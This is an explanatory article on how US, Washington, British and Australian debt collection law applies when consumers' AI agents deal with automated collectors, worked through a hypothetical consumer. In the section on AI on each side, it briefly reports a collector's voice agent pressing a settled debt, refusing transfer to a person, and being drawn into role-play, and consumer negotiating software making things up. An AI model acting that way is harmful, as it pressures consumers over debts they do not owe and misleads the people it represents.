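# Rules for AI agents that represent consumers against automated creditors and debt collectors

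## What happens when a consumer's AI agent meets an automated debt collector?

In 2022, about a quarter of American adults with a credit record had a debt in collections. For most of the industry's history, debt collectors relied on clerks, telephones and form letters. They now also use AI systems that call people, talk with them and ask for payment, and some consumers have begun to respond with AI systems of their own.

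A collector's agent is an AI system that contacts or negotiates with consumers for a creditor or debt collector. A consumer's agent is an AI system that communicates or negotiates for a person who owes, or allegedly owes, a debt. An agent's principal is the person or firm it acts for.

The main US federal law on debt collection, the Fair Debt Collection Practices Act (FDCPA), dates from 1977, long before consumers had AI agents. Congress passed it because abusive collection was contributing to bankruptcies, marital instability, lost jobs and invasions of privacy. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the industry's main federal regulator, restates these reasons in *Protecting families and honest businesses from debt collection abuses*.

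### From a missed payment to a garnished wage

With a credit card, for example, the creditor (the business that extended the credit) does its own collecting in the first months after a missed payment. It has the whole account history, including purchases, payments and earlier conversations. It may also want to keep the customer, so it may agree to a hardship plan or waive a fee. After about 180 days without payment, a US bank charges the account off, which means it stops counting the balance as an asset it expects to recover. This is only a bookkeeping step, and the customer still owes the money.

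The bank may then place the account with a collection agency, which works for a share of what it recovers and usually has far fewer records. Or it may sell the account, along with thousands of others, to a debt buyer. Bits about Money's *The waste stream of consumer finance* describes charged-off debt as the finance industry's waste product. *Credit card debt collection*, an informal essay whose figures are rough, puts the average defaulted card debt at about $2,000 and the median between $500 and $1,000. Portfolios a few months delinquent sell for only around 5 cents on the dollar, and older ones for less.

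A single $700 account doesn't justify much of a collector's time, so collectors have always looked for the cheapest way to handle many accounts at once, and a voice agent costs less than a clerk. A lawyer's fee would also use up most of what a consumer saves through a good settlement, which is why there is a market for software that negotiates for a few dollars a month.

For its 5 cents, the buyer often gets little more than a row in a spreadsheet, along with any errors in that row. In its annual report on the FDCPA, the CFPB (2025) counted about 207,800 debt collection complaints in 2024, and the most common complaint was about attempts to collect a debt that consumers said they did not owe. Of these consumers, 60 percent said the debt was not theirs, 28 percent blamed identity theft and 10 percent said they had already paid. People who complain are not a random sample, and some of them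 will be mistaken, but this has been the most common complaint every year since the CFPB began taking debt collection complaints in 2013.

Some of the errors start at the bank. CFPB examiners found that certain card issuers had miscalculated the deadline for suing over debts (the statute of limitations) and then given the wrong deadline to the debt collectors who bought those debts, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB Releases Annual Report on Fair Debt Collection Practices Act (FDCPA)* (2025).

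If calls and letters bring nothing in, the debt's owner can sue. Small cases used to be hardly worth filing. Stanford law professor David Freeman Engstrom told The New York Times that technology has cut the marginal cost so far that debt buyers can profit from smaller balances. The newspaper's *It's Easier Than Ever for Debt Collectors to Take Consumers to Court* (2026) places debt cases among the most frequently filed civil suits. How much a buyer must prove varies by state. Gibb (2026), in the trade newsletter *Daily Digest*, reports that the Colorado Supreme Court ruled unanimously in May 2026 that a debt buyer broke state law by suing without properly documenting that it owned the debt. The same issue reports that a debt buyer won an appeal in Texas although the consumer disputed its ownership.

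A consumer who does not answer the summons in time normally loses by default, even with a valid defense. The company that sued can then use the judgment to collect from the consumer's wages and bank accounts. For ordinary consumer debts, federal law limits wage garnishment, in which the employer withholds part of a worker's pay for the creditor, to a quarter of take-home earnings, and less for the lowest paid. Some income, such as Social Security, is largely protected, though the account holder may have to claim the protection. By this stage, the debt buyer wants to know where the consumer works and banks. The consumer wants to know what happened, and may never have heard of the company that sued.

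### Which rules reach whom

The FDCPA regulates how debt collectors pursue debts that people take on for personal, family or household purposes. It forbids collectors to harass or abuse consumers, make false or misleading representations, or use unfair means of collecting. Within five days of first contact, a collector must also provide a validation notice, which describes the debt and the consumer's right to dispute it, unless the first contact included that information or the consumer has already paid. Consumers can sue collectors for violations. Regulation F, the CFPB's detailed rule under the statute, has been in force since November 2021.

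The FDCPA mainly defines a debt collector as a business whose principal purpose is collecting debts or one that regularly collects debts owed to others. A bank collecting its own card accounts in its own name normally meets neither test. So the FDCPA doesn't cover a call from the card issuer in month three, but it does cover the same call from an agency in month eight.

Debt buyers are harder to classify because they collect for themselves. In *Henson v. Santander* (2017), the Supreme Court held unanimously that a debt buyer does not collect debts "owed another" merely because someone else made the loan. The ruling did not change the first definition, which can still cover a buyer that does little except collect. A diversified lender that buys a few portfolios may well fall outside both definitions.

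Federal law bans unfair and deceptive practices throughout consumer finance, including by creditors, and the CFPB treated the card issuers' errors over limitation periods as unfair under that kind of ban. Some state statutes, including California's, also extend collection rules to creditors. Chris Willis, a lawyer speaking in Troutman's *Servicing and Collections in Flux* (2026), called collection one of the primary areas of state enforcement against both creditors and collectors, because the complaints are visible and the cases are simple, such as when somebody made a statement they shouldn't have or called too often. States also license collection. Gibb notes that Connecticut's banking department ordered a California company to stop after it placed accounts with a licensed agency but held no state licence itself.

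These duties apply whether a person or a machine makes the call. The FDCPA gives the consumer's side rights but sets no rules for its conduct, so any rules for a consumer's agent have to come from elsewhere.

### The AI on each side

*WIRED* described one automated collection call in May 2026, and Futurism retells it. Eve, a voice agent for the company ProCollect, tried to collect $266 from a man identified as Ben over a dispute with a former landlord that he had already settled. Eve offered him payment by card or bank transfer and would not transfer him to a person, so he began testing what else the system would do and drew it into a role-play in which his debt was a giantess. Some minutes later the call went to a person, who confirmed that the debt was settled.

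This is only one anecdote, but the complaint figures would lead anyone to expect this kind of failure, in which the record is out of date and the system on the other end of the line has no apparent way to correct it. If Ben had sent his own agent with proof of the settlement, it might have presented that proof to Eve repeatedly without getting the record corrected.

The scale of automated collection is harder to establish. Altur, a startup that sells such voice agents, places over 2.5 million debt calls a month, according to Futurism. That figure is not a count of American calls. Y Combinator's company profile, *Altur*, says the startup collects for banks and launched in Mexico. Gibb's summary of the *WIRED* investigation puts the industry total at tens of millions of calls a month. Some startups automate more than calls. CollectWise advertises software that researches a debtor's assets and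 prepares litigation papers for attorneys, according to Y Combinator's *CollectWise Automating Consumer Debt Collection with AI*. Its marketing also claims that it doubles recovery rates at half the cost.

The simplest tool on the consumer's side is call screening. Apple (2025) added a feature to its iPhone software that asks unknown callers for their name and reason for calling before the phone rings. The feature doesn't negotiate, but a collector's automated agent may have to speak to another machine before it reaches the consumer.

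The collection company TrueAccord wrote in *Anticipating the Trend* (2025) that most consumers who use AI against a collector ask a general chatbot for advice or a script to read out, and that agents acting alone were some way from mass adoption. It also observed that an aggressive email is more likely to make a chatbot recommend disputing the debt, which gives collectors a new reason to be polite. Lawyers and collectors on a panel that Gibb summarises were already seeing AI-drafted dispute letters and court pleadings. Many of the counterclaims were frivolous, but all were time-consuming to deal with.

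AI agents that handle collection calls themselves have existed on a small scale for a few years. TechCrunch reported in 2024 on Cambio, a startup whose software at first listened in on collection calls and suggested replies to the consumer. Customers then asked it to take over the calls. Cambio had each customer sign a power of attorney, which it emailed to collectors who wanted proof. It started with people willing to pay in full, because there was little to negotiate and so less for the software to get wrong. Early on, the software still had trouble with making things up.

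Kikoff, which sells credit-building accounts, asks collectors to reduce its customers' debts. The customer picks a debt and gives Kikoff permission to contact the collector. An offer typically arrives within five business days, and the customer can accept it or let it lapse. In April 2026, Kikoff described a voice agent that makes these requests for eligible accounts. The company reported that debts fell by an average of 30 percent in an earlier pilot.

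General-purpose agents have since gained similar abilities. PYMNTS's *Grok Bot Calls Customer Service, but Humans Remain on the Hook* (2026) describes how Grok Bot calls a business for a paying subscriber, works through the phone menu, waits on hold and negotiates a bill. Under Cursor's *Grok Bot Terms*, the subscriber is "the caller of record" and is solely responsible for the call. Most everyday use seems less contentious than debt negotiation. The consumer in CBS News' *How people are using AI agents to handle annoying tasks*, from November 2026, had her agent return online purchases and book a visit from the electric company. But an agent that can call about an electric bill is technically able to call about an old credit card debt, so TrueAccord's 2025 judgement about mass adoption may soon be out of date. A notice for collectors in AccountsRecovery Daily Digest's *Recognizing and Handling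 Consumer-Side AI Agents on Your Calls* warns that consumers' tools already screen, record, negotiate and send disputes on a schedule. It adds that collectors often won't know they are dealing with one, which also makes it hard to count the calls that are automated on both sides.

An agent may reach a settlement with a debt collector, but customers of some large US banks have to send the money themselves. PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won't Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026) reports that these banks let outside agents see a customer's accounts but not move money on their own. JPMorgan Chase's chief executive has ruled out bill payments too, according to PYMNTS's *Jamie Dimon Slams the Door on Rogue AI Agents* (2026). PYMNTS's *UK's FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026) reports that Britain's Financial Conduct Authority plans to write a framework for agents' identity, delegated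 authority and accountability, but it isn't binding yet.

### Who counts as vulnerable

A vulnerable consumer is someone whose finances, health, language or circumstances make harm from debt collection more likely. British regulators look for poor health, recent life events such as bereavement or job loss, low savings, and low confidence or skill with money. Vulnerability is more a situation than a type of person, and most people will experience at least one of these at some time. People in collections have often experienced several at once, because illness reduces people's wages and many cardholders default after losing wages.

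Intelligent Contacts, a software vendor and not a neutral source, concedes in its blog post *iOS 26 Call Screening* that consumers often avoid collectors' calls. TrueAccord notes that many people are uncomfortable negotiating. Some suspect a scam, which is reasonable when a stranger calls about a debt they don't recognise. Others have no money to offer and see no point in telling the collector.

If a consumer disputes a debt in writing within 30 days of receiving the validation notice, the collector must stop collecting until it has sent verification. A person who has stopped opening letters will miss that deadline, and may miss the summons after it. The best argument for a consumer's agent is that it responds when the consumer doesn't. But somebody too ill or too frightened to deal with a collector is also badly placed to check what the agent agreed to.

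### Ana's case

Ana is a hypothetical consumer who works part-time in a hospital laundry, lost hours after an illness, and is a month behind on her rent. She owes $2,400 on a credit card that she last paid about four and a half years ago. The bank charged off the account and sold it to a debt buyer whose only business is collecting debts, so the FDCPA and Regulation F apply. At 5 cents on the dollar, the buyer would have paid about $120 for her account, but it probably paid less because the debt is old. Its file contains her name, a phone number, an old address, the balance, and a date of last payment that may be wrong.

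That date affects whether the buyer can still sue her. Limitation periods for card debt commonly run from three to six years, depending on the state, so the buyer may have lost that right or may have months left. In many states, even a small new payment restarts the limitation period.

Ana could pay $40 a month, or at most $900 at once if her sister lent her the money. The buyer does not know this, and Ana does not know about the $120. Any settlement between $120 and $900 would leave the buyer ahead before costs, but it will hold out for whatever it thinks a lawsuit would bring. If the deadline for suing has passed, Ana may do better to pay nothing.

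The consumer has an AI agent on her phone with access to her bank balance, payslips and messages. She has told it to answer collectors, ask for proof and bring any offers to her. She accepts offers and makes payments herself.

A debt buyer's voice agent calls and asks for Ana. Her own agent answers and offers to handle the matter. The voice agent must confirm who is on the line before it mentions a debt, because a collector may not discuss one with just anyone. The industry has not settled whether software like Ana's counts as the consumer or as a third party.

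## Must a collector deal with a consumer's AI agent?

US federal law, including the FDCPA and Regulation F, does not require a debt collector to deal with a consumer's AI agent. A collector may talk to a consumer's agent in some circumstances, but the consumer can sue if it reveals her debt to the wrong party. Washington State, Britain and Australia expect collectors to deal with certain representatives, but their rules were not written for AI agents, and some fit software better than others.

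### Whom a collector may talk to

The federal ban on third-party disclosure bars a collector from communicating about a debt with anyone outside a fixed list, unless an exception applies. Section 1006.6(d) of Regulation F, in the July 2026 text of eCFR's *Communications in connection with debt collection*, lists the consumer, the consumer's attorney, the creditor, the creditor's attorney, the collector's own attorney and, where other law permits, a credit bureau. Debt counsellors and the consumer's adult children are not on the list, and the section doesn't mention software.

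For this purpose, "consumer" includes the consumer's spouse, her legal guardian, her parent if she is a minor, whoever administers her estate if she has died, and certain people who take over a mortgaged home. If Ana were married, the debt buyer could discuss the $2,400 with her husband without asking her, but not with the sister who might lend her the money. insideARM's *AI Agents Calling Third Parties* reports that an AI vendor was keen to run campaigns of automated calls to spouses. Members of an industry discussion group immediately reacted badly, although the FDCPA permits a collector to communicate with a spouse who doesn't owe the debt.

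A consumer may especially want to keep a debt from their spouse. The ACCC's *Debt collection guideline* (2021), which Australia's competition and financial regulators issue jointly, describes a 2012 case in which a collector knew that a woman had hidden her debt from her husband and suggested that two sheriff's officers would come to the house in a marked car. The court found this unduly harassing and coercive.

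Regulation F has four exceptions to the list. A court can permit a disclosure, and a collector that has won a judgment can disclose what is reasonably necessary to enforce it. A collector may also ask other people where the consumer lives or works, provided it doesn't mention the debt. The buyer's address for Ana is old, so it could ask her agent where she lives even if it treated the agent as an unrelated third party.

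The most important exception here is for the "prior consent of the consumer given directly to the debt collector". The official commentary, in the CFPB's *Communications in connection with debt collection*, explains that a collector cannot rely on consent given to a creditor or a previous collector. If Ana told her bank that it could talk to her agent, a debt buyer cannot rely on that consent, and if the buyer resells the account, she has to give consent again. The permission that Kikoff's customers give in its app has the same weakness, because they give it to Kikoff, not to the collector.

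The Federal Trade Commission's *Staff Commentary on the Fair Debt Collection Practices Act* says that consent doesn't have to be in writing, but that silence is not consent. The FTC published it in 1988, when it was the statute's main enforcer. The commentary also says that if a third party offers to pay and states that the consumer has authorised it, the collector can normally presume that this is true. A consumer's agent would benefit from the same presumption, but the commentary was never binding, and its example concerns someone offering to pay. Relying on a third party's statement is also hard to reconcile with consent "given directly".

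All of this concerns what a collector may do. Consent lifts the ban on talking to Ana's agent, and the buyer can still decline.

### Tool, third party or something like a lawyer

Collectors disagree about what a consumer's agent is. Scott Wortman, a lawyer on a July 2026 industry panel that Gibb summarises, said it is neither the consumer nor a legal person. He called it "a tool, a communication channel, purporting to act on behalf of the consumer". TrueAccord describes two camps. One sees the agent as an extension of the consumer, just as a business's AI is an extension of the business. The other sees it as a third party, to whom a collector might not be allowed to reveal anything.

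The statute's wording gives the tool reading some support. The ban covers communicating with any "person" outside the list, and software isn't a person. The FDCPA also defines communication as conveying information "directly or indirectly to any person through any medium". If Ana's agent is a medium, the buyer is speaking to Ana when it speaks to the agent, much as if it had left her a voicemail.

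But "indirectly to any person" could also cover the company that runs the agent, if its servers keep a transcript of the call. In an older version of this problem, the FTC's staff allowed a collector to go through a telephone operator or telegraph clerk as long as it gave only the information needed to put the message through. A call screener that takes a name would pass that test, but an agent that hears the balance and negotiates over it would not.

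Regulation F's treatment of email supports the opposite view. The regulation sets out procedures for collecting by email, even though an email provider also stores whatever a collector writes to a consumer. One of those procedures requires the creditor to warn consumers that other people with access to the address may see the messages.

Courts came close to the underlying question in *Hunstein v. Preferred Collection*, where a collector gave a man's details to the company that printed and mailed its letters. A panel of the Eleventh Circuit ruled in 2021 that he could sue over this as a third-party disclosure. The full court dismissed the case in 2022 because he had suffered no concrete harm, so it never decided whether the disclosure was illegal.

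The tool reading is probably the better one for an agent like Ana's, which runs on her phone and brings every offer back to her. It is weaker when a company with its own fee at stake decides what to offer and when. Heath Morgan, another member of the July panel, worried that a collector might disclose sensitive information, without authority, to debt settlement companies that send bots to negotiate. In that case the collector is dealing with a business, even though the business communicates through a bot.

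Under the tool reading, the buyer's voice agent could discuss Ana's debt once it had checked that the software on the line was hers. It would ask for a date of birth or part of a Social Security number, as it would with a human caller.

Under the third-party reading, the voice agent has to stop before it mentions the debt. It can ask Ana's agent to have her call back, because the FTC's staff did not count such a request as a communication about a debt if the collector didn't reveal its line of business. Ana then calls after her shift, proves who she is and tells the buyer that her agent may discuss the account. This would take a few minutes, but it may be the hardest part of the process for someone who has the agent because she can't face collectors.

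Once the buyer has Ana's direct consent, it can lawfully talk to her agent under either reading. A collector that gets this consent doesn't need to wait for a court to decide the agent's legal status.

Under either reading, the buyer can still call Ana as well, unless she has a lawyer. Under 15 U.S.C. 1692c(a)(2), a collector that knows a lawyer represents the consumer on a debt, and knows or can easily find the lawyer's name and address, must deal with the lawyer instead of the consumer. It may contact the consumer directly if the lawyer agrees to that or doesn't respond within a reasonable time.

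In the FTC staff's view, the rule applies however the collector learned of the lawyer, even without formal notice. But a collector need not assume that the lawyer also handles the consumer's other debts, and it isn't automatically presumed to know what the creditor knew. Under the CFPB's commentary, a collector may respond if the consumer contacts it herself, but it may not then resume contact as if she no longer had a lawyer.

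Software can't trigger this rule because "attorney" here means a licensed lawyer. The FTC's staff used "attorney" and "counsel" interchangeably. A court can discipline a lawyer who lies to a collector or abandons a client, which is one reason to trust lawyers with the role. A power of attorney, such as the one Cambio's customers signed, authorises somebody to act but doesn't make them an attorney in this sense. A law firm that took Ana on as a client and used AI to handle her correspondence would trigger the rule, because a lawyer would represent her.

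Ana could therefore end the calls with a letter from a legal aid lawyer, but not with one from her agent. She could also end them herself by notifying the buyer in writing that she refuses to pay or wants no more contact. The buyer could then contact her only to confirm that it is giving up or to tell her about a remedy it may pursue, such as a lawsuit. She can send the notice electronically if the buyer accepts electronic messages from consumers. But the notice would also end the negotiation, and the buyer could still sue. Federal law doesn't let her require the buyer to talk to her agent instead of her.

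### Authenticate or hang up

Erwin (2025), in *Unmasking the Bot*, listed questions that existing law leaves open: how an agency knows that it has authority to speak to a bot acting for a consumer, whether doing so is a third-party disclosure, and whether the agency should authenticate the bot. Erwin, head of compliance at Finvi, which sells software to collectors, advised asking the caller whether it is a bot, since most will admit it (whether they must is a separate question). The agency should then get the consumer's explicit consent before continuing. Alternatively, it may adopt a policy of not dealing with bots, state the policy and politely end the call.

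The July 2026 panel focused more on procedure. Brooke Teal said her company had set up a formal process for communications it suspects come from AI. Shelly Gensmer-Cleek described AI-generated disputes with obvious formatting errors and warned that engaging with unauthorised tools carries compliance risk. The session's recommendations included using multi-factor checks or touch-tone prompts to confirm that the consumer had authorised the agent, and keeping lasting records that link the agent's actions to the consumer. TrueAccord mentions similar options, such as having the consumer come to the phone to confirm her identity.

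The panel also suggested training staff to recognise AI by its "tells", such as delays, overly formal language and perfect recitation of account details. This is risky if the agency's policy is to hang up on AI, because staff could also hang up on some of the people most likely to need patience. Someone speaking through an interpreter also pauses, and a nervous person reading from a collection letter will recite the account details perfectly.

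Collectors have good reason to worry about impostors. An agent that knows Ana's date of birth and Social Security number might be hers, or it might belong to someone who bought those details after a data breach. If the debt buyer confirms the debt to a thief, the thief can call Ana, pose as the debt buyer and quote the right balance. An abusive former partner might already know her details. FS-ISAC, the finance industry's cybersecurity body, tells fraud teams in an event notice, *When Machines Move Money* (2026), that they are not alone if they can't tell customers, authorised agents and fraudsters apart.

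There is also a financial reason, because a consumer who proves an FDCPA violation can recover up to $1,000 in statutory damages, plus any actual losses and legal fees. The buyer probably paid less than $120 for Ana's account. Another Gibb digest, from December 2025, lists third-party disclosure among almost every collector's biggest worries and reports a Virginia lawsuit over a validation notice that a collector sent to the wrong person. Regulation F gives collectors some protection from liability for honest mistakes with emails and texts if they follow set procedures, but it has no equivalent procedure for talking to an AI agent.

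Biometric Update's *Trust in the age of agentic AI* repeats an estimate by Pindrop, which sells fraud detection, that one call in 599 is fraudulent. The figure isn't specific to debt collection, and fraud may well be more common among AI callers. But even at ten times that rate, a collector that hung up on every AI agent would turn away about 59 genuine callers for each impostor.

Some of those callers would make the next call themselves, but the people an agent helps most would not. The collector also loses a chance to arrange a payment.

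The ban restricts what a collector conveys, so the collector can still accept almost any information from an unverified agent, including proof of payment, a dispute or an account of hardship, as long as it doesn't confirm the debt in the process. It can then reply to the consumer at an address or number it already has good reason to use. ProCollect would have needed to do only this for Ben, whose debt was already settled. Bargaining requires an exchange of information, so it makes sense for the collector to ask the consumer directly for consent at that point, once, and keep a record of it. An outright ban on AI callers, which Erwin presents as acceptable, protects the collector more than the consumer.

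A ban on AI callers would not cover everything an agent sends, either. If Ana's agent drafts a dispute and she sends it in time, the buyer has to treat it as her dispute.

### Washington's duty to communicate

In 2023, Washington State amended its 1986 Credit Services Organization Act to require collectors to deal with one kind of paid representative, the credit services organization. These businesses charge a fee to help people improve their credit ratings, usually by disputing items on their credit reports. Washington State Legislature's *Final Bill Report ESHB 1311* (2023) summarises the amendments, which became chapter 144 of that year's laws and took effect on July 23, 2023.

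Collectors wanted this law. AccountsRecovery credits the Washington Collectors Association with getting it through the legislature, and ACA International, the national trade body, counted it among the association's prominent bills that session. The duties it put on the representative help explain its appeal to collectors.

A credit services organisation must have the consumer's written authorisation before it contacts a credit bureau, creditor or collection agency. Its first written communication must contain enough information for the recipient to investigate the account. The prohibited practices listed in the summary include failing to communicate in writing on the consumer's behalf, so an agent that only makes phone calls would probably not comply. It must also redact certain personal information from what it sends, unless including the full number or date is lawful and necessary for the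 purpose.

The organisation must give the consumer a monthly statement of the work done, with copies of the letters sent on her behalf and an accounting of any of her money it held or paid out. It must keep these statements for four years after the agreement ends. It needs her explicit written approval to use her signature. Contracts can last no longer than 180 days, and she can cancel within five working days of signing. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for damages, and that seems to include collectors.

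In return, under the section as set out in FindLaw's *Required communication*, a creditor, collection agency or credit bureau "shall communicate" with such an organisation if it knows that the organisation represents the consumer and knows or can readily find the organisation's name and address. The wording resembles the federal attorney rule. The duty lapses if the organisation doesn't respond to a communication within 30 days or if the consumer expressly directs the collector not to deal with it. Counsel Stack's *Required communication* shows the section still in the state's 2026 code.

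There are further exceptions for an account in dispute. A collector need not communicate with the organisation about it in any of these situations:

- the consumer's credit report already shows the account as paid, settled or otherwise resolved
- the account no longer appears on the report
- the collector has provided the verification that the FDCPA requires
- a debt buyer has provided the account documents that state law requires
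- the collector reasonably determines that the dispute is frivolous or irrelevant under federal credit reporting law

The last of these is the act's main protection against disputes not made in good faith. The collector decides whether a dispute was made in good faith, but must decide reasonably.

Suppose Ana lives in Spokane and pays a company whose AI disputes debts for its customers. With her written authorisation, the company can ask the debt buyer for proof, and the buyer has to respond to the company. The buyer owes this duty to the company, so nobody needs to decide whether the AI is a person. But once the buyer has sent the required documents, it no longer has to communicate with the company about the disputed account. It could then ignore the company just as the two sides might start to discuss a settlement. The section also doesn't ban the buyer from contacting Ana directly.

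The act would not help her with her current agent unless a company charges her for the representation. A free service falls outside the act, so it has neither the duties nor the right to a response. The act also exempts various lenders, along with attorneys, real estate brokers and securities dealers, so an app that lends under a licence and also negotiates debts might be exempt. A separate chapter, the Washington State Legislature's *Debt Adjusting*, regulates companies that negotiate or manage people's debts and sets its own rules on fees, contracts and prohibited acts. A service that only negotiates settlements may fall under that chapter instead and get no benefit from the 2023 duty.

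The state law also doesn't clearly solve the federal consent problem, because credit services organisations aren't on Regulation F's list and Washington's duty applies "unless otherwise required by law". A cautious collector would want to receive the consumer's authorisation in a form that also counts as consent given directly to the collector. A signed form addressed to the collector by name would be safer than a general one that stays in the company's files.

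The act's best feature as a model for AI agents is that it gave each side something it wanted. Collectors got written authority and enough detail to investigate, and consumers' representatives got a right to an answer. The lopsided votes are evidence that this was politically acceptable, but not that it has worked well since. An AI agent could easily meet most of the requirements, such as sending the consumer a copy of every letter. But the duty to answer would be useful to Ana only if it also covered free services and negotiation.

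### Britain and Australia

In Britain, lenders must generally deal with whoever acts for the customer. Under section 7.12 of CONC, the consumer credit part of the Financial Conduct Authority's handbook, a lender must not refuse to deal with a debt adviser "or with another person acting on behalf of a customer" without an objectively justifiable reason (FCA, *Lenders’ responsibilities in relation to debt*, shown as last updated in July 2020). It needs the same kind of reason to contact the customer directly without her consent. It may not refuse a payment that a representative offers, or have a policy of refusing to negotiate with certain third parties. The lender must also make sure that debt collectors acting for it comply.

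The FCA's guidance gives examples of good reasons. A lender may be justified in refusing to deal with a representative if it can show that the representative has broken consumer protection law or the FCA's own rules. It may be justified in contacting the customer directly if it has repeatedly tried and failed to reach the representative, or if it reasonably believes that the representative is acting against her best interests. It may also write to her to send a statutory notice or to point her to free debt advice. If it is in dispute with the representative, it should explain its position to both of them as soon as practicable.

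The words "another person" raise the same difficulty as in the United States, because software isn't a person. But a company that negotiates through software is one, and a British lender that hung up on every such company's agent would struggle to reconcile this with the ban on refusing certain third parties as a matter of policy. The lender could ask whether the company is authorised, because negotiating with a lender on a borrower's behalf is a regulated activity under *The Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 (Regulated Activities) Order 2001* (2001). FCA rules also require a debt advice firm to communicate transparently with lenders, so that its customer's interests don't suffer.

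The rules don't address a borrower who runs the software herself, as Ana does, though the FCA's planned framework for AI agents may. *Is Your Contact Centre Ready for Consumer Bots?* (2026), a notice for a British training webinar, told call centres in February that AI-driven calls were already happening.

Australia's guideline is the most detailed of these on what counts as authority. It explains how the regulators interpret the law, but it isn't law. Consumer Protection WA's *Making contact with a debtor* was still referring creditors to the joint guideline in November 2024. The 2021 edition gives a debtor the right to an authorised representative, such as a financial counsellor, a solicitor or a carer. A collector should not contact the debtor directly once it knows, or should know, that she has one.

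A collector should not put unnecessary obstacles in the representative's way, for example by insisting on its own form when the written authority already contains the necessary information. Spoken authorisation is enough if somebody records it, even in a file note. Written authorisation should, as far as possible, identify the debtor, the creditor, the account and the representative, and state whether it is ongoing or limited. Ana's agent could generate that document in seconds. If the debt were sold, she should not have to repeat herself, because under the ACCC guideline the seller should pass on the representative's details and the new owner should normally use them.

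A collector can contact a debtor directly if her representative doesn't respond. The normal wait is seven days, after which the collector warns the representative in writing and waits another seven. That is less than half the time Washington allows. The collector may also contact the debtor directly if she asks it to. It may do the same if it has told her that it requires written authority to communicate only through the representative and receives none within a reasonable time, again normally seven days. This last exception doesn't apply if the representative is a solicitor.

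The guideline lists warning signs about representatives. If more than one is present, the collector may be entitled to contact the debtor directly, though it should explain why and give her time to make other arrangements. The signs include misleading conduct, failing to tell the debtor about offers, making decisions that are likely to increase what she owes, charging for help she could readily get free, and taking payment from her to negotiate a settlement. Financial counsellors, lawyers and qualified accountants are exempt from this test. A paid AI negotiator is not, and charging a fee could be enough for it to show the last two signs, however well it behaved. A free one would avoid that problem in Australia, although it would have no right to a reply in Washington.

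## Do limits on harassment still work when machines call and machines answer?

If the debt buyer won't deal with Ana's agent, its voice agent can keep calling her phone at almost no cost per call. The main federal limit on such calls is section 1006.14 of Regulation F. Most of that section still works when software answers, because it limits the number of calls a collector places. The weak point is the seven-day pause in calls that should follow a conversation with the consumer, because it is unclear whether a conversation with her agent starts the pause.

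### What section 1006.14 forbids

The CFPB's *§ 1006.14 Harassing, oppressive, or abusive conduct*, published with official commentary, opens with a general ban. When collecting a debt, a collector must not do anything whose "natural consequence" is to harass, oppress or abuse somebody. The ban applies in every medium, regardless of the collector's intent.

A narrower ban on repeated phone calls and conversations does require intent to annoy, abuse or harass someone at the called number. The CFPB assumes that collectors intend the natural consequences of their actions, so a consumer doesn't have to show malice when a program places the calls. Separate federal law restricts calls that use artificial voices without consent, but section 1006.14 applies equally to calls made by clerks and machines.

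Regulation F attaches numbers to the narrower ban through the call-frequency presumption. It presumes that a collector complied if, for a particular debt, the collector:

- called the person no more than seven times in seven consecutive days, and
- did not call within seven days of a phone conversation with that person about the debt, counting the day of the conversation as the first day.

Regulation F presumes a violation if the collector exceeds either number. The CFPB explains in its *Debt Collection Rule FAQs* that these numbers are not a cap, because evidence can overturn both presumptions.

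A consumer can overturn the presumption of compliance by pointing to the pattern of calls, such as two unanswered calls within five minutes or all seven in one day. She can also show that the collector left voicemails in quick succession, had used abusive language before, or kept calling after she said she didn't owe the debt or didn't want to hear about it again.

A collector that called too often can argue that the law required the call, that the call concerned active litigation, that the consumer had asked for information, or that the call gave her urgent news that could help her avoid a harm outside the collector's control. In the CFPB's examples, a collector may have a good excuse for redialling at once when the line drops near the end of a long settlement discussion, but it has none for calling about a "one-time only" discount that supposedly ends tomorrow if it could offer the same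 discount for weeks.

A call counts toward the limit if it connects, even if it rings unanswered, drops after somebody picks up, or goes straight to voicemail. A busy signal doesn't count. Calls to all of a person's numbers are added together, so a collector that calls eight different numbers for Ana once each in a week has gone over the limit.

The count runs separately for each debt, however. The CFPB gives the example of a collector with three debts from one consumer, which can place 21 unanswered calls in a week and keep the presumption of compliance. Suppose the buyer had also bought three of Ana's medical debts. With four debts it could place 28 unanswered calls a week, or four a day. Ana could argue that four calls a day show an intent to harass, but she would have to prove it. (Student loans that were serviced under a single account number count as one debt.)

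The seven-day pause also applies only to the debts discussed. If Ana talks to the buyer about the credit card alone, the buyer can still place 21 unanswered calls that week about the medical debts. If she mentions all four debts, the pause covers them all, even if the buyer called about just one. An agent could routinely mention every debt for her. Still, the per-debt count gives the least protection to people with many debts, who are often in the worst trouble.

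Texts and emails don't count toward the call limit, but the general ban on harassment covers them. The CFPB considers numerous unsolicited texts a day, several days in a row, likely to be harassment. It also looks at the combined effect of all channels. If a collector places seven unanswered calls in a week and also sends multiple unsolicited emails, the combination is likely to be harassment, even though the calls alone are within the presumption of compliance and the emails alone would be lawful. A collector can program its system to stop at seven calls, but the CFPB gives no number for texts or emails, so the collector has to judge how many are too many.

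### When software answers the phone

Suppose the buyer's voice agent calls about the credit card on Monday, March 1. Ana's agent picks up, and the two systems discuss a payment plan. The call connected, so it counts as one of the buyer's seven calls. It also starts the pause if it counts as a telephone conversation "with the person".

If the agent is a tool that Ana communicates through, the conversation was with her. The pause runs from March 1 through March 7, and the buyer can call again on March 8. If her agent discusses the debt on each call, the buyer can place four calls in the four weeks to March 28 (on March 1, 8, 15 and 22) and stay within the presumption.

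If the agent is a third party, the buyer hasn't spoken to Ana and doesn't have to pause its calls. It can call every day without exceeding seven calls in seven days, which makes 28 calls in the same four weeks. Ana would then be worse off than if she had answered once herself, because the buyer would have had to wait a week before calling again.

A buyer that relies on this reading also can't discuss the debt with the agent unless Ana has consented directly. It may ask a third party where she lives, but normally only once. The Code of Federal Regulations (2025) allows a second enquiry only if the third party requests it, or if the collector reasonably believes both that the first answer was wrong or incomplete and that the third party now has better information.

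The hardest case is a buyer that has Ana's consent to negotiate with her agent but claims that these negotiations never start the pause. The claim follows the literal wording but makes little sense, since the buyer has just had the discussion it was calling to have. A careful collector would start the pause whenever the two agents discuss the debt. At worst, that delays its next call by a week, and it can still email in the meantime.

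The pause also applies when the consumer places the call. Under the tool reading, Ana's agent could extend the pause indefinitely by calling the buyer every six days. She has easier ways to stop the calls, so this loophole probably matters little.

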